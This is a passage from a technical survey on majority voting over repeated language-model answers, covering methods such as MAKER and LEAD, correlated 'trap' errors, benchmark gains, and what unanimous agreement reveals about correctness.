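Before the vote, MAKER also discards any response that is longer than 750 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) or in the wrong format, and samples again. Meyerson and colleagues call this red-flagging. They assume that a model that has become confused tends to show it in more than one way.

At step 539,011, for example, the model missed that disk 2 was stuck under disk 1. It therefore counted three legal moves when there should have been only one under the strategy, rechecked the position repeatedly, and hit the 2,048-token limit before finishing its answer. About 10% of responses longer than roughly 700 tokens were wrong, compared with about 0.1% of shorter ones.

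Because so few responses were that long, discarding them hardly changed the overall error rate, and it did not change the k the task required. But it reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. It also required a few more calls. If a share v of responses is valid, the number of calls rises by a factor of 1/v.

In error-correcting codes, an erasure is a symbol that the receiver knows is missing, while an error is a symbol that looks normal but is wrong. Discarding a suspect answer turns an error into an erasure, which requires only another sample to fix. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik, 2026) extends the mathematics of such codes to groups of cooperating AI agents, but only for erasures. Agents in its model may fail to answer but never give a wrong answer, and the paper states that confidently wrong messages and correlated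 failures lie outside the theory. The theory therefore doesn't cover the wrong answers at step 10,241, which passed both of MAKER's checks and entered the vote.

A fixed length limit also requires knowing how long a good answer should be, which is easy to find out when a million steps are alike. *Frustratingly Easy Majority Voting Using Length Conditioning* (2026) instead proposes keeping the long answers and weighting each vote by how likely an answer of that length is to be right, as estimated separately for each question.

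### A puzzle with a few hard steps

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested the same kind of voting on a second puzzle, Checkers Jumping. The board is a row of 2n + 1 cells, with n red checkers on the left, n blue ones on the right and an empty cell between them. The aim is to swap the two groups. Checkers move only forward, either sliding into the empty cell or jumping into it over one checker of the other colour. The solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, so even the largest board tested, with n = 17, needs only 323.

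As in MAKER, the prompt contained an optimal strategy, and each call received only the current position and returned one move and the new position. The models could not use tools. Pushkin and Abbé ran two OpenAI models, o4-mini and GPT-5.2, at low reasoning effort, and two open models, Qwen3-235B-Thinking and DeepSeek-V3.1-Thinking. They made 50 runs in each condition, except for DeepSeek and some baselines on Towers of Hanoi, which had 25.

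Sampling many answers to every step showed where the errors fell. On Towers of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 0.08 at every step. On Checkers Jumping, most steps had an error rate near zero, but a few had rates above 0.5. These steps, which are traps in the sense used earlier, appeared for o4-mini from n = 12 and for GPT-5.2 at n = 15.

When the models made mistakes, they usually picked the right move but wrote down the new position wrongly. Where a red checker joined a long run of red checkers, o4-mini tended to leave one out, and GPT-5.2 tended to add an extra blue checker to a long run of blues. Language models are known to have trouble copying long runs of identical symbols, which don't occur in Towers of Hanoi because every disk has its own number. Pushkin and Abbé suspect that numbering the checkers or the cells would remove many of these errors, but they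 did not test this.

The table gives the percentage of runs that solved the whole puzzle with one answer per step, with voting until one answer led by three votes, and with the method Pushkin and Abbé propose.

| Model | n | Moves | One answer per step | Lead-by-3 voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 143 | 14 | 76 | 100 |
| o4-mini | 12 | 168 | 0 | 16 | 56 |
| o4-mini | 13 | 195 | 0 | 0 | 76 |
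| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 195 | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 224 | 36 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 255 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 288 | 4 | 96 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 323 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Qwen3 | 14 | 224 | 0 | 100 | 84 |
| Qwen3 | 15 | 255 | 0 | 94 | 96 |
| Qwen3 | 16 | 288 | 0 | 0 | 60 |

Voting sometimes improved accuracy as Condorcet's theorem predicts. It raised the share of puzzles solved from 0 to 100% for Qwen3 at n = 14 and from 4 to 96% for GPT-5.2 at n = 16. At other sizes it did not help, and the number of moves does not explain the difference. GPT-5.2 with voting solved every puzzle of 224 moves, none of 255, nearly all of 288 and none of 323. A larger board is harder only if it contains a step that the model usually gets wrong.

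*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) proposes voting on the small steps of business tasks. It assumes that errors are independent because each sample has its own random seed, that the error rate of a step is below one half, and that wrong answers tend to differ from one another. Different seeds do make the samples at any one step independent. But at a hard step in Checkers Jumping, the other two assumptions fail, and independent samples repeatedly give the same wrong position.

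The comparison may somewhat understate MAKER's performance, because Pushkin and Abbé used its voting rule without its red flags. They doubt that red flags would catch systematic errors, since a model can be confident in a wrong position. But MAKER's format check for Towers of Hanoi rejected any position that did not contain each of the twenty disks exactly once. Every valid position in Checkers Jumping has the same number of checkers, so a similar check could count them and reject a position with one missing.

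### One hard step among a million

Suppose again that p = 0.999 at each of a million steps and that k = 3, so that the chain succeeds 99.9% of the time. If a single step instead has p = 0.4, with all the wrong answers identical, the average accuracy over all steps changes by less than one part in a million. But the right answer wins the vote at that step with probability 1/(1 + 1.5³), so the chain succeeds only about 23% of the time. Raising k to 10 makes the other steps safer, but it lowers the probability of getting the hard step right to 1/(1 + 1.5¹⁰), and the chain then succeeds less than 2% of the time.

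If the remaining 60% at that step is split equally between two wrong answers, the right answer is the most common one and wins with probability at least 54% at k = 3 and at least 90% at k = 10.

If even one of the million steps had p = 0.4 and all its errors gave the same wrong answer, MAKER's run would have had about a three-in-four chance of failing. The error-free run is therefore much better evidence that Towers of Hanoi has few or no such steps, for this model and prompt, than the sample of 10,000 steps is.

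### Looking several steps ahead

LEAD (Lookahead-Enhanced Atomic Decomposition) first identifies hard steps with a test that takes little compute. It samples n answers to the current step, where n is the size of the puzzle, and accepts the answer if they all agree. If they disagree, it samples sequences of the next eight moves and positions instead of one, starting from both the current position and the previous one. If a sequence from the previous position doesn't reproduce the move already made, LEAD discards it and samples another. Each remaining sequence counts as one vote on the current step, and voting continues until one answer leads by three.

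Pushkin and Abbé's intuition is that a model that writes out several future positions can notice a contradiction and correct itself. Their measurements also suggest a simpler mechanism, that a hard step is often easier when the model reaches it from an earlier position. At n = 15, GPT-5.2's hardest step was number 63. The model got it right 50% of the time when a sequence began at that step, 74% when it began one step earlier, and 100% when it began two or three steps earlier. So p(x) was low for the question "what comes next from this position?" and high for a slightly different question with the same answer.

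In the same measurements, sequences that began at step 62 were right about that step 74% of the time, and equally often about step 63. Evidently a sequence that started correctly stayed correct. After the system discards the sequences that got step 62 wrong, almost all the remaining votes on step 63 from the earlier position are right, as are half of those from the current position. Each round adds one vote from each position, so the wrong answer can hardly ever get ahead.

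Results from removing parts of the method support this reading. Without the second starting position, o4-mini's success at n = 13 fell from 76% to 0, even though the model still wrote eight moves ahead. Without the eight-move lookahead, but with votes from both positions, it fell to 28%. The check for contradictions with earlier moves mattered less. At n = 12, o4-mini did slightly better without it, though with 50 runs the difference could easily be chance.

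LEAD still relies on disagreement among samples to detect hard steps, so it can miss a step where the model consistently gives the same wrong answer. If a step has p = 0.05 and only one possible wrong answer, 17 samples will all be wrong about 42% of the time. Pushkin and Abbé found that wrong consensus in this first round would have brought success close to zero for GPT-5.2 at n = 17 and Qwen3 at n = 16. They drew 70 answers in those two cases, which reduces the 42% to about 3% but sends many more steps to the lookahead vote. The 80% and 60% in the table come from this adjusted version, which used about 21 times as many tokens as simple voting for GPT-5.2. At the other sizes, LEAD used about four to six times as many tokens as simple voting.

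### What a supplied strategy leaves out

In both experiments the researchers supplied the strategy, the division into steps and a complete description of the situation at each step. Meyerson and colleagues call the remaining work *execution*, as opposed to *insight*, which covers ideas, plans and strategies. The insight in a decomposition tree lies in choosing the subquestions, which a puzzle with a fixed strategy never tests. Voting is also unusually easy to apply to these puzzles because two moves are either identical or different, whereas someone has to judge whether two paragraphs give the same answer.

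Meyerson and colleagues went slightly beyond execution in a test on long multiplication. Some model calls proposed ways to split a problem into two simpler ones, others voted on the proposals, and the system repeated this up to a fixed depth. With gpt-4.1-mini throughout, a larger k raised the success rate to 100% for products of two five-digit numbers and to 95% for six-digit ones. Multiplication, however, has a well-known method and a checkable answer.

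Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, tested voting on another task with known answers, computing an MD5 hash (a fixed-length fingerprint of a message), which takes 196 dependent steps in 64 rounds. One copy of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the driver, requested each step in order and carried the intermediate numbers forward. Other copies did the arithmetic, with three samples and a majority vote for each operation. The typical arithmetic error was subtracting the wrong multiple of 2³², and voting removed almost all of these errors. But the driver's choices were not voted on, and most failed runs failed because of those choices. In seven long runs the driver skipped from round 39 to round 48, which it did in none of the successful ones. Voting on the arithmetic could not fix this, because every operation the driver did request could be correct.

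Failures of agents on less structured tasks also tend to begin with a choice. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studied 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, mostly on research questions. The original fault typically occurred 18% of the way through the run, and most faults were wrong decisions or invented facts. In 56 runs the fault lay in a plan or a policy, so restoring the agent's earlier state and continuing would have repeated it. Claude, a language model, annotated the runs. The study included only failures, so it does not show how often such faults occur.

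Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures*, tested voting on plans. A model had to combine some of 26 disaster-response tools, such as flood mapping and damage assessment, into a workflow, and the prompt gave no strategy. In one condition, GPT-4o-mini wrote 32 plans for each of 183 tasks. At least one plan was correct on 139 tasks, but the plan with the most votes was correct on only 121. Across all conditions, voting failed to select an available correct plan on 10 to 19% of tasks. Three reviewers examined 60 of the incorrect plans that won the vote and confirmed that 57 contained real mistakes, such as a wrong tool or a wrong connection between steps.

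These mistakes were often systematic. When Chen and colleagues ran the smaller model Qwen3.5-9B twice under the same conditions, a right plan lost the vote in both runs on 25 tasks, and on 24 of them the same wrong plan won both times. The prompt could also greatly affect how often a wrong plan appeared. On one task, a wrong plan received 25 of GPT-4o-mini's 32 votes under one prompt and 1 under another.

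## How much voting gains when one model answers many times

Most measurements of voting come from benchmarks, not from decomposed tasks. Researchers sample one model many times on each question and compare the vote's score with a single answer's. The gain has ranged from almost nothing to about 24 percentage points, depending on the model and the questions.

### The first results

Wang and colleagues sampled 40 answers to every question from each of four language models and compared the vote over them with a single answer, in which the model chose the most probable word at every point. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM scored 56.5% with the single answer and 74.4% with the vote. The smaller LaMDA rose from 17.1% to 27.7%, and the still smaller UL2 from 4.1% to 7.3%. The largest gain in the study was LaMDA's on MultiArith, another set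 of arithmetic word problems, from 51.8% to 75.7%. Gains were much smaller on some other subjects. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, PaLM rose from 79.0% to 80.7%.

A large vote converges on the model's most common answer, so it raises accuracy by about 1 − p(x) on questions where that answer is right and lowers it by about p(x) on the others. The average gain is large only when a model is often but not reliably right on many questions. PaLM was in that position on GSM8K, but UL2 was nearly always wrong. A model that is nearly always right also has little to gain.

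A useful way to compare models of different strength is by the share of a single answer's errors that voting removes, after subtracting the errors it adds. For PaLM on GSM8K, voting removed a net 17.9 of 43.5 points of error, or 41%.

With newer models, accuracy often doesn't rise steadily with the number of samples, though Roitman's textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still describes it that way. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) found that newer models' gains level off early and that accuracy sometimes falls at high sample counts. It recommends saving voting for difficult problems, but whether voting helps there depends on the kind of difficulty.

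### Most questions lose and the average rises

Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, tested voting on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, answered each question 64 times. Voting over the 64 answers was less likely to be right than a single answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Voting still raised average accuracy, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. Before analysing 151 of the questions, Bahuguna predicted that voting would hurt accuracy on at least a third of them. It did so on 60.3% for Qwen and 65.6% for Llama.

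Both results can hold because voting can gain more on a question than it can lose. If the modal answer is wrong, p(x) is below 50%, so a vote can lower accuracy by at most 50 points. If the modal answer is right, p(x) can be as low as just over 25% with four options, so a vote can raise accuracy by almost 75 points. The largest losses Bahuguna observed were 47 points for Qwen and 46 for Llama, and the largest gains were 66 and 70.

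Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 60 of them p(x) = 0.2 and a wrong answer is the most common. On another 25, p(x) = 0.45 and the right answer is the most common. The model always gets the remaining 15 right. A single answer per question gets about 38 of the 100 right. A large vote gets 40 right, although it lowers accuracy on the first 60 questions from 20% to zero.

The share of questions on which voting lowers accuracy is less informative than it sounds. Qwen's vote was wrong on about 63% of the questions, and on nearly all of those a single answer would sometimes have been right. That alone produces a share close to 56.6%. Bahuguna also counted any decrease as a loss, so a question that fell from 2% to 0 counted as much as one that fell from 45% to 0. The study does show that voting removed only about 4% of Qwen's errors and 6% of Llama's on these questions. Llama's result is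 weaker evidence because its accuracy was barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

### Choosing which questions to vote on

If voting helps some questions and hurts others, a rule that votes only where it helps should do better than always voting or never voting. Bahuguna calculated the best score such a rule could reach by using the answer key to pick the best number of votes, from 1 to 64, for each question. The result was 48.6% for Qwen and 44.0% for Llama, 14 and 17 points above a single answer. These figures are somewhat too high because Bahuguna used the same samples to choose the number of votes and to score it. Bahuguna estimates a reachable gain of 10 to 12 points for Qwen and 11 to 14 for Llama.

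Much of this potential gain comes from luck. When the most common answer to a question is wrong, the best choice is usually to take one answer and accept its small chance of being right. Even a rule that always made the best choice would get most of these questions wrong.

No rule that Bahuguna tested without the answer key came close. One rule sampled eight answers, returned the most common if at least three quarters agreed, and otherwise took a vote of 64. It scored 36.8% for Qwen and 31.2% for Llama, within 0.2 points of always voting, and none of its 22 versions did meaningfully better. The rule had little room to improve on always voting because it returns the winner of a vote in either case, and when eight answers largely agree, a vote of 64 usually has the same winner. It did use about a third fewer samples.

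Another rule used the model's uncertainty about each token. If the average uncertainty over four samples was low, the rule returned their most common answer, and otherwise it used the full vote. On the 151 questions for which Bahuguna had the necessary data, Qwen scored 31.8% whether it used this rule, a single answer or the full vote. The average covered a response of about 600 tokens, only one of which was the answer. Leaving out that token changed the average, which was about 0.22, by 0.0005, so the rule mostly measured how predictable the model's prose was.

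Bahuguna then looked at Qwen's answer token alone. When a sample disagreed with the most common answer, Qwen still typically gave its chosen letter odds of at least 780 million to one over the next most likely letter. Within a question, right answers did not have detectably higher odds than wrong ones. Across questions, confidence at the answer token differed slightly, with 82% of right answers and 76% of wrong ones above a high cut-off, but this does not help to choose between conflicting answers to one question. Bahuguna infers that the reasoning before the answer token had already settled the answer. The measurement is consistent with that explanation but does not show when the model settled on a letter.

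### Reasoning makes wrong answers coincide

Bahuguna could not test models that write out long reasoning before answering, because the hosted versions were unavailable or too expensive to run to completion. Althoubi tested open models instead. Alibaba's Qwen3 can answer with or without long reasoning using the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training), so differences in size or training data can't explain any gap between the two modes. Althoubi used versions with 8 and 32 billion parameters and collected eight answers to each of 1,171 questions from five benchmarks. Including four other models, the study collected 74,944 answers.

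Its central measure is the *collision index*, the probability that two wrong answers drawn at random from the same question are identical. For one question it is

C = Σ n_a(n_a − 1) / [n(n − 1)],

where n is the number of wrong answers, n_a is the number that give the particular wrong answer a, and the sum covers all the different wrong answers. Suppose that two of eight answers are right, four say 12, one says 15 and one says 20. Then n is 6 and the index is (4 × 3)/(6 × 5) = 0.4. If all six wrong answers were the same, it would be 1, and if they all differed, it would be 0. The two right answers would win the vote only in the last case.

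*Which Answers Agree?* (Gui, Chen and Shen, 2026) calculates how much the accuracy of voting can depend on whether the wrong answers agree. In its example, 8 of 20 stored answers to a question are right, and the vote is taken over nine chosen at random. The vote is right 20.5% of the time if the 12 wrong answers are all identical, and 97.8% of the time if they all differ. Both cases have the same record of right and wrong answers, so that record alone cannot predict how well voting works.

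The table gives Althoubi's average collision index for each comparison. MATH-500, AIME and AMC contain mathematics problems with open answers. GPQA Diamond questions have four answer options, and questions in MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test, have ten.

| Benchmark | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
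| AIME | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

In all ten comparisons, wrong answers matched each other more often when reasoning was on. On the mathematics problems, the models also gave far fewer distinct answers with reasoning. On MATH-500, the 8B model gave 339 distinct answers with reasoning and 522 without it.

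One possible explanation is that models get only the hardest questions wrong when they reason, and that people and models alike make more uniform mistakes on those. Althoubi repeated the comparison using only questions on which both modes gave at least two wrong answers. Reasoning again had the higher index in all nine comparisons with enough questions. The ten results are not independent, since they come from two models and the same five benchmarks. Many of the individual differences are small enough to be chance, but all ten would rarely go in the same direction by chance.

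More uniform mistakes should make voting less useful, but reasoning also makes mistakes rarer, so how the wrong answers are spread can decide the vote on fewer questions. Althoubi counted the questions with at most three right answers out of eight, where the right answer can win only if the wrong ones split. These made up 36.9% of the questions with reasoning off and 13.6% with it on. On GPQA Diamond, the share for the 8B model fell less, from 47.0% to 33.9%.

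Althoubi argues that the two effects roughly cancel out. On MATH-500, a vote of eight answers added 1.1 points for the four models that reasoned and 3.5 points for the four that did not, but in both groups it removed a quarter of the errors the models made when answering once. On the other four benchmarks, voting removed 16% of the errors for the reasoning models and 9% for the others, so if anything it worked better with reasoning.

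The evidence that errors became concentrated is stronger than the evidence that this made votes worse. On questions where only a minority of answers were right, the most common answer was right 9.8% of the time for reasoning models and 14.4% for the others, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.10). Althoubi also uses error concentration to explain why Bahuguna's agreement rule failed, but that can't be the whole explanation, because neither of Bahuguna's models was a reasoning model.

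### Weighting votes by confidence

A vote can also give more weight to answers that seem more trustworthy. Wang and colleagues tried this in 2022 by weighting each PaLM answer by the probability the model had assigned to it, adjusted for length. On GSM8K the weighted vote scored 74.1%, compared with 74.4% for the plain vote. They found that the adjusted probabilities of different answers were very similar, so weighting hardly changed the count.

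Althoubi tested seven ways of weighting votes, six using a single signal, such as response length or the model's own check of its answer, and one combining all six. Across eight models and five benchmarks, this made 280 comparisons with plain voting. None showed a significant improvement after a correction for the number of tests. Without the correction, only five did, fewer than the 14 or so expected by chance. The weighted and plain votes gave the same result in 98.5% of cases, and when they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time.

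Some signals also changed meaning between modes. In Althoubi's combined method, a high probability at the answer counted for an answer from the 8B Qwen3 model with reasoning off and against it with reasoning on. Using weights tuned in one mode would make the votes worse in the other.

*Frustratingly Easy Majority Voting Using Length Conditioning* does report consistent gains over plain voting. It weights answers by length separately for each question, whereas Althoubi applied the length signal in the same direction everywhere, so both results may be correct. Althoubi used only eight samples per question and did not test methods that discard doubtful answers before the vote.

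### When all five answers are the same

Voting has less room to improve strong models' answers, because they usually repeat the same one. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026), each of eight models answered every five-option question from the American law school admission test five times. The six stronger models gave the same answer all five times on 92 to 97% of the 77 questions from a test published after the models' training, and on 89 to 95% of 1,037 older questions.

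The table gives results on the older questions. The "separate run" column gives scores from a different part of the study, in which each model answered once. The bottom two are small models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1.

| Model | Separate run (%) | First of five (%) | Vote of five (%) | Errors corrected | Errors added | Same answer five times (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8 | 97.3 | 99.0 | 18 | 0 | 92.8 |
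| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9 | 97.1 | 98.0 | 13 | 4 | 91.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6 | 97.6 | 98.6 | 14 | 3 | 93.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.7 | 97.1 | 97.8 | 9 | 2 | 94.9 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.2 | 97.2 | 98.4 | 14 | 2 | 92.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 93.2 | 94.5 | 94.9 | 11 | 7 | 88.9 |
| R1 Distill 7B | 56.7 | 58.7 | 62.6 | 98 | 58 | 35.3 |
| R1 Distill Llama 8B | 63.2 | 63.9 | 68.9 | 99 | 48 | 44.6 |

Ku concludes that the strong models' errors are deterministic, because they usually gave the same wrong answer all five times on the questions they missed. The small models gained 3.9 and 4.9 points from voting, but voting also changed many right answers to wrong ones.

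GPT-5's results fit the first conclusion badly. Its first answer was wrong on about 28 questions, and the vote corrected 18 of them without making any correct answers wrong. Nearly two thirds of its errors were therefore random, and at most the remaining ten or so could have been the same wrong answer every time. Voting removed only 9% and 14% of the small models' errors, but they gained more points because they started with far more errors.

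In the separate run, however, GPT-5 scored 98.8% with one answer per question, only 0.2 points below its vote of five. Either the first of its five answers was unusually poor or the two runs differed in some way. Averaging the scores of all five answers would give a steadier baseline than using the first alone. For most of the strong models, the true gain could be anywhere between almost nothing and the figure Ku reports. The small models gained at least as much against either baseline.

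### Models of late 2026

Newer models in 2026 show the same pattern on questions with short answers. *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (2026) sampled 30 answers to each of 500 problems from two reasoning models, Nano and Super, which each got 96.1% of samples right. Nano gave a mix of right and wrong answers on 65 problems and Super on 63, compared with 195 for an older 70-billion-parameter model. Voting can change the expected score only on such problems. Both models answered more than 430 problems correctly every time, so they can have missed only a handful every time, and most of their errors were on problems they sometimes solved.

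Gui and colleagues used stored answers that recent reasoning models gave to 3,600 questions from SuperGPQA, a test covering 285 graduate subjects. With nine votes, Qwen3.6, the best of the four model settings, got 66.0% of the questions right. Increasing the votes from nine to 17 added between 0.19 and 0.56 points across the four settings. If random error caused most of the remaining mistakes, nearly doubling the votes should have removed more of them. The other pools of answers they examined gained up to 3.3 points from the extra votes, except for one that lost 0.2.

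On long tasks, the same model's attempts differ much more. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), models attempted each software engineering task five times. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra earned full credit on every attempt for 15 tasks and on at least one attempt for 36. The corresponding counts for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 were 9 and 47. On game-building tasks in *CUA-SWE* (2026), GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all three attempts on 34.5% of tasks and at least once on 62.1%. These models make plenty of random errors, but voting is a poor way to remove them because two working programs rarely have identical code. Tests or a reviewer are needed to find the attempt that worked.

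Other long tasks show the opposite. *Era by Eon* (2026) ran AI agents three times on each of eight questions about knowledge hidden in a company's records. Claude Fable 5.1 was right in 18 of 24 runs (75%), and its six failures came from getting two questions wrong all three times. A majority vote over the three runs would also have scored 75%, with six of eight questions right. Eight questions are too few to estimate how common this is.

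### From benchmarks to subquestions

Someone who wants to vote inside a decomposition tree needs to know how often the model's most common answer is wrong on the subquestions the tree produces. A benchmark measures this for its own questions, which differ from subquestions in several ways that matter for voting.

GPQA's wrong options are written to be plausible, as Bahuguna points out, which probably makes traps more common than they are among ordinary subquestions. Decomposition is supposed to produce easier questions, on which a model may be right 97 or 99% of the time. The gain from voting is then small on each question but can matter over a long chain. If errors were independent between steps, every answer in a 20-step chain would be right 58% of the time at the 97.3% accuracy of GPT-5's first answers, and 82% of the time at the 99.0% accuracy of its vote. Starting from the separate run's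 98.8% accuracy, voting would raise that chance from 79% to 82%.

Answer format also matters. Multiple-choice questions have few wrong options, so wrong answers are more likely to match, and Althoubi's collision index was higher on them than on most of the mathematics problems. Most subquestions have no list of options, which should favour voting, but someone has to decide which answers count as the same. This choice has a large effect even in mathematics. Gui and colleagues found that a vote over nine answers from a small model scored 54.9% when a mathematical checker read the answers and 37.4% when a simpler rule kept only the last boxed expression, because the simpler rule found no usable answer in over a third of the responses.

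Benchmarks also score each question separately, whereas a tree combines its answers. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), models graded each research submission four times against lists of checks. Claude Opus 5.5 was slightly more consistent than GPT-6 Astra on individual checks, at 94.9% versus 89.7% on one of the lists. But it gave only 57.7% of submissions the same overall grade all four times, compared with 86.5% for GPT-6 Astra. A submission passed a stage only if it passed every check in that stage, and Opus 5.5's inconsistent verdicts seem to have fallen more often on checks that decided the result. These figures measure consistency and don't show whether the grades were right.

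A model's score can also change from one set of runs to the next. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) gave models 30 engineering problems, each made unsolvable by a flaw. Claude Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of them in three runs, but only 12 in a later run. Either the model behind the service had changed or its answers vary more than the first three runs showed. Samples collected on a single day would not detect a change in the model, since they all come from the same version of the service.

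A more direct approach is to measure the gain on one's own subquestions. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) shows that two answers per question, checked against known right answers, are enough to bound the accuracy of voting with more answers. The share of right answers estimates the average of p(x), the chance that the model answers question x correctly, and the share of questions with both answers right estimates the average of p(x)². The accuracy of a three-answer majority vote is the average of 3p(x)² − 2p(x)³, so only the average of p(x)³ is missing, and the other two averages limit it to a range.

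In the invented set of ordinary questions and traps, 78% of single answers are right, and when the model answers each question twice, both answers are right on 72.4% of questions. A vote of three must then score between 75.3% and 82.8%, and its actual score is 80.0%. This range excludes the 87.6% that Condorcet's formula gives for independent voters, and calculating it requires two answers per question and an answer key. The method is less useful for planning a large vote. Sets A and B, introduced earlier, would give the same two measurements, yet accuracy approaches 100% on one and 80% on the other as votes accumulate. Telling them apart takes more answers to each question.

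## What agreement among samples says about correctness

Estimating p(x) requires an answer key, which the subquestions of a real task don't have. A person or program that receives a subanswer sees only how the samples split, such as five votes to none or three to two. Agreement usually makes an answer more likely to be right, but how much more likely depends on how often the samples agree on a wrong answer.

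### The value of a lead when p is fixed

Under Condorcet's assumptions and with a known p, an answer that leads by d votes is right with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^d).

This is List's result about margins, written as a probability instead of odds. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) applies it to a panel of 14 with p = 0.7. Before anyone sees the votes, the majority has a 94% chance of being right. An 8–6 split lowers that to 84.5%, because a lead of two votes is weak evidence.

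If an answerer is right 78% of the time, five identical answers out of five give a probability of 1/(1 + (0.22/0.78)⁵), or 99.8%, that the answer is correct. That figure holds only if p(x), the chance of a correct answer on the question at hand, is 0.78, and the votes can't confirm this. Five samples all agree 59% of the time whether p(x) is 0.9 or 0.1, but in the second case they almost always agree on the wrong answer. Sasahara and colleagues point out that swapping p and 1 − p changes which side wins but not how often the samples split. The value of a unanimous vote therefore depends on how common questions with high and low p(x) are.

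### Five out of five in the running example

In the invented set, 80% of questions are ordinary (p(x) = 0.95) and 20% are traps (p(x) = 0.1). The chances of the two kinds of unanimous vote are

all five right: 0.8 × 0.95⁵ + 0.2 × 0.1⁵ = 0.619

all five wrong: 0.8 × 0.05⁵ + 0.2 × 0.9⁵ = 0.118.

All the samples agree on 73.7% of questions, and the unanimous answer is right with probability 0.619/0.737, or about 84%. Almost all the unanimous right answers come from ordinary questions, and almost all the unanimous wrong ones come from traps. The formula with p = 0.78 gives a chance of error of about one in 560, but the actual chance is about one in six.

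| Split of five votes | Share of questions | Majority right if p is always 0.78 | Majority right in the invented set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 73.7% | 99.8% | 84.0% |
| 4–1 | 22.9% | 97.8% | 71.3% |
| 3–2 | 3.4% | 78.0% | 54.8% |

More agreement still means a better chance of being right, but the formula overestimates that chance in every row. The gap grows when answers pass up a tree. If a root answer depends on five subanswers all being right, and the samples are unanimous on each, the formula puts the root answer's chance of being right at 99%. With subquestions drawn at random from the invented set, the chance is 42%.

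Drawing more samples makes a unanimous vote more reliable, but only slowly. When all twenty samples agree, the answer is right 92% of the time, but this happens on only 31% of questions. The improvement depends on the model giving the right answer to ordinary questions slightly more often (95% of samples) than it gives the wrong answer to traps (90%). If it gave the wrong answer to traps 95% of the time, a unanimous vote would be right about 80% of the time, whether it came from five, twenty or a hundred samples.

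The overall rate of agreement is a warning sign. An answerer with p(x) = 0.78 on every question would be unanimous on only 29% of them, far fewer than 73.7%. Sasahara and colleagues propose comparing the observed rate of splits with the rate that independent, equally accurate voters would produce. They caution that either dependence between voters or a mixture of easy and hard questions can lower the rate of splits. For repeated samples from one model, either explanation is a reason to distrust the formula, but neither shows which unanimous answers are wrong.

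### Errors that repeat in every sample

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how often language models repeat the same wrong answer. For each question, they took the answer the model gives when it always chooses the most probable word, then drew 15 more answers with some randomness. A second model judged whether the answers meant the same thing. They call a wrong answer a *self-consistent error* if all 15 samples match it, and an *inconsistent error* otherwise.

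This definition is much stricter than the definition of a systematic error. If a model gives the same wrong answer to a trap question 90% of the time, 15 samples will all give that answer only about 21% of the time.

Tan and colleagues tested nine models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but their number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors, which agreement among samples does not reveal, therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' errors. The models tested did not use long reasoning, and the result may not hold for models that do.

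They also tested whether other signals could find these errors. Such a signal is usually scored by its AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The table gives the range of scores over four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and two sets of questions.

| Signal | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
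|---|---|---|
| Average probability of the words in the answer | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| The model's own verdict on whether the answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe trained on the same set of questions | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe trained on the other set | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |

*Semantic entropy* measures disagreement by grouping the samples by meaning, and it is zero when they all fall into one group. It fails on self-consistent errors almost by definition, because Tan and colleagues selected these errors for agreement. The decline of the other signals is more informative. Even *probes*, small classifiers trained on labelled examples to predict errors from a model's internal activations, did worse on self-consistent errors.

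Tan and colleagues found that the two models they compared seldom shared self-consistent errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. They therefore added a probe on a second model's activations, which raised the scores on self-consistent errors to between 0.81 and 0.93 when both probes trained on the same set of questions.

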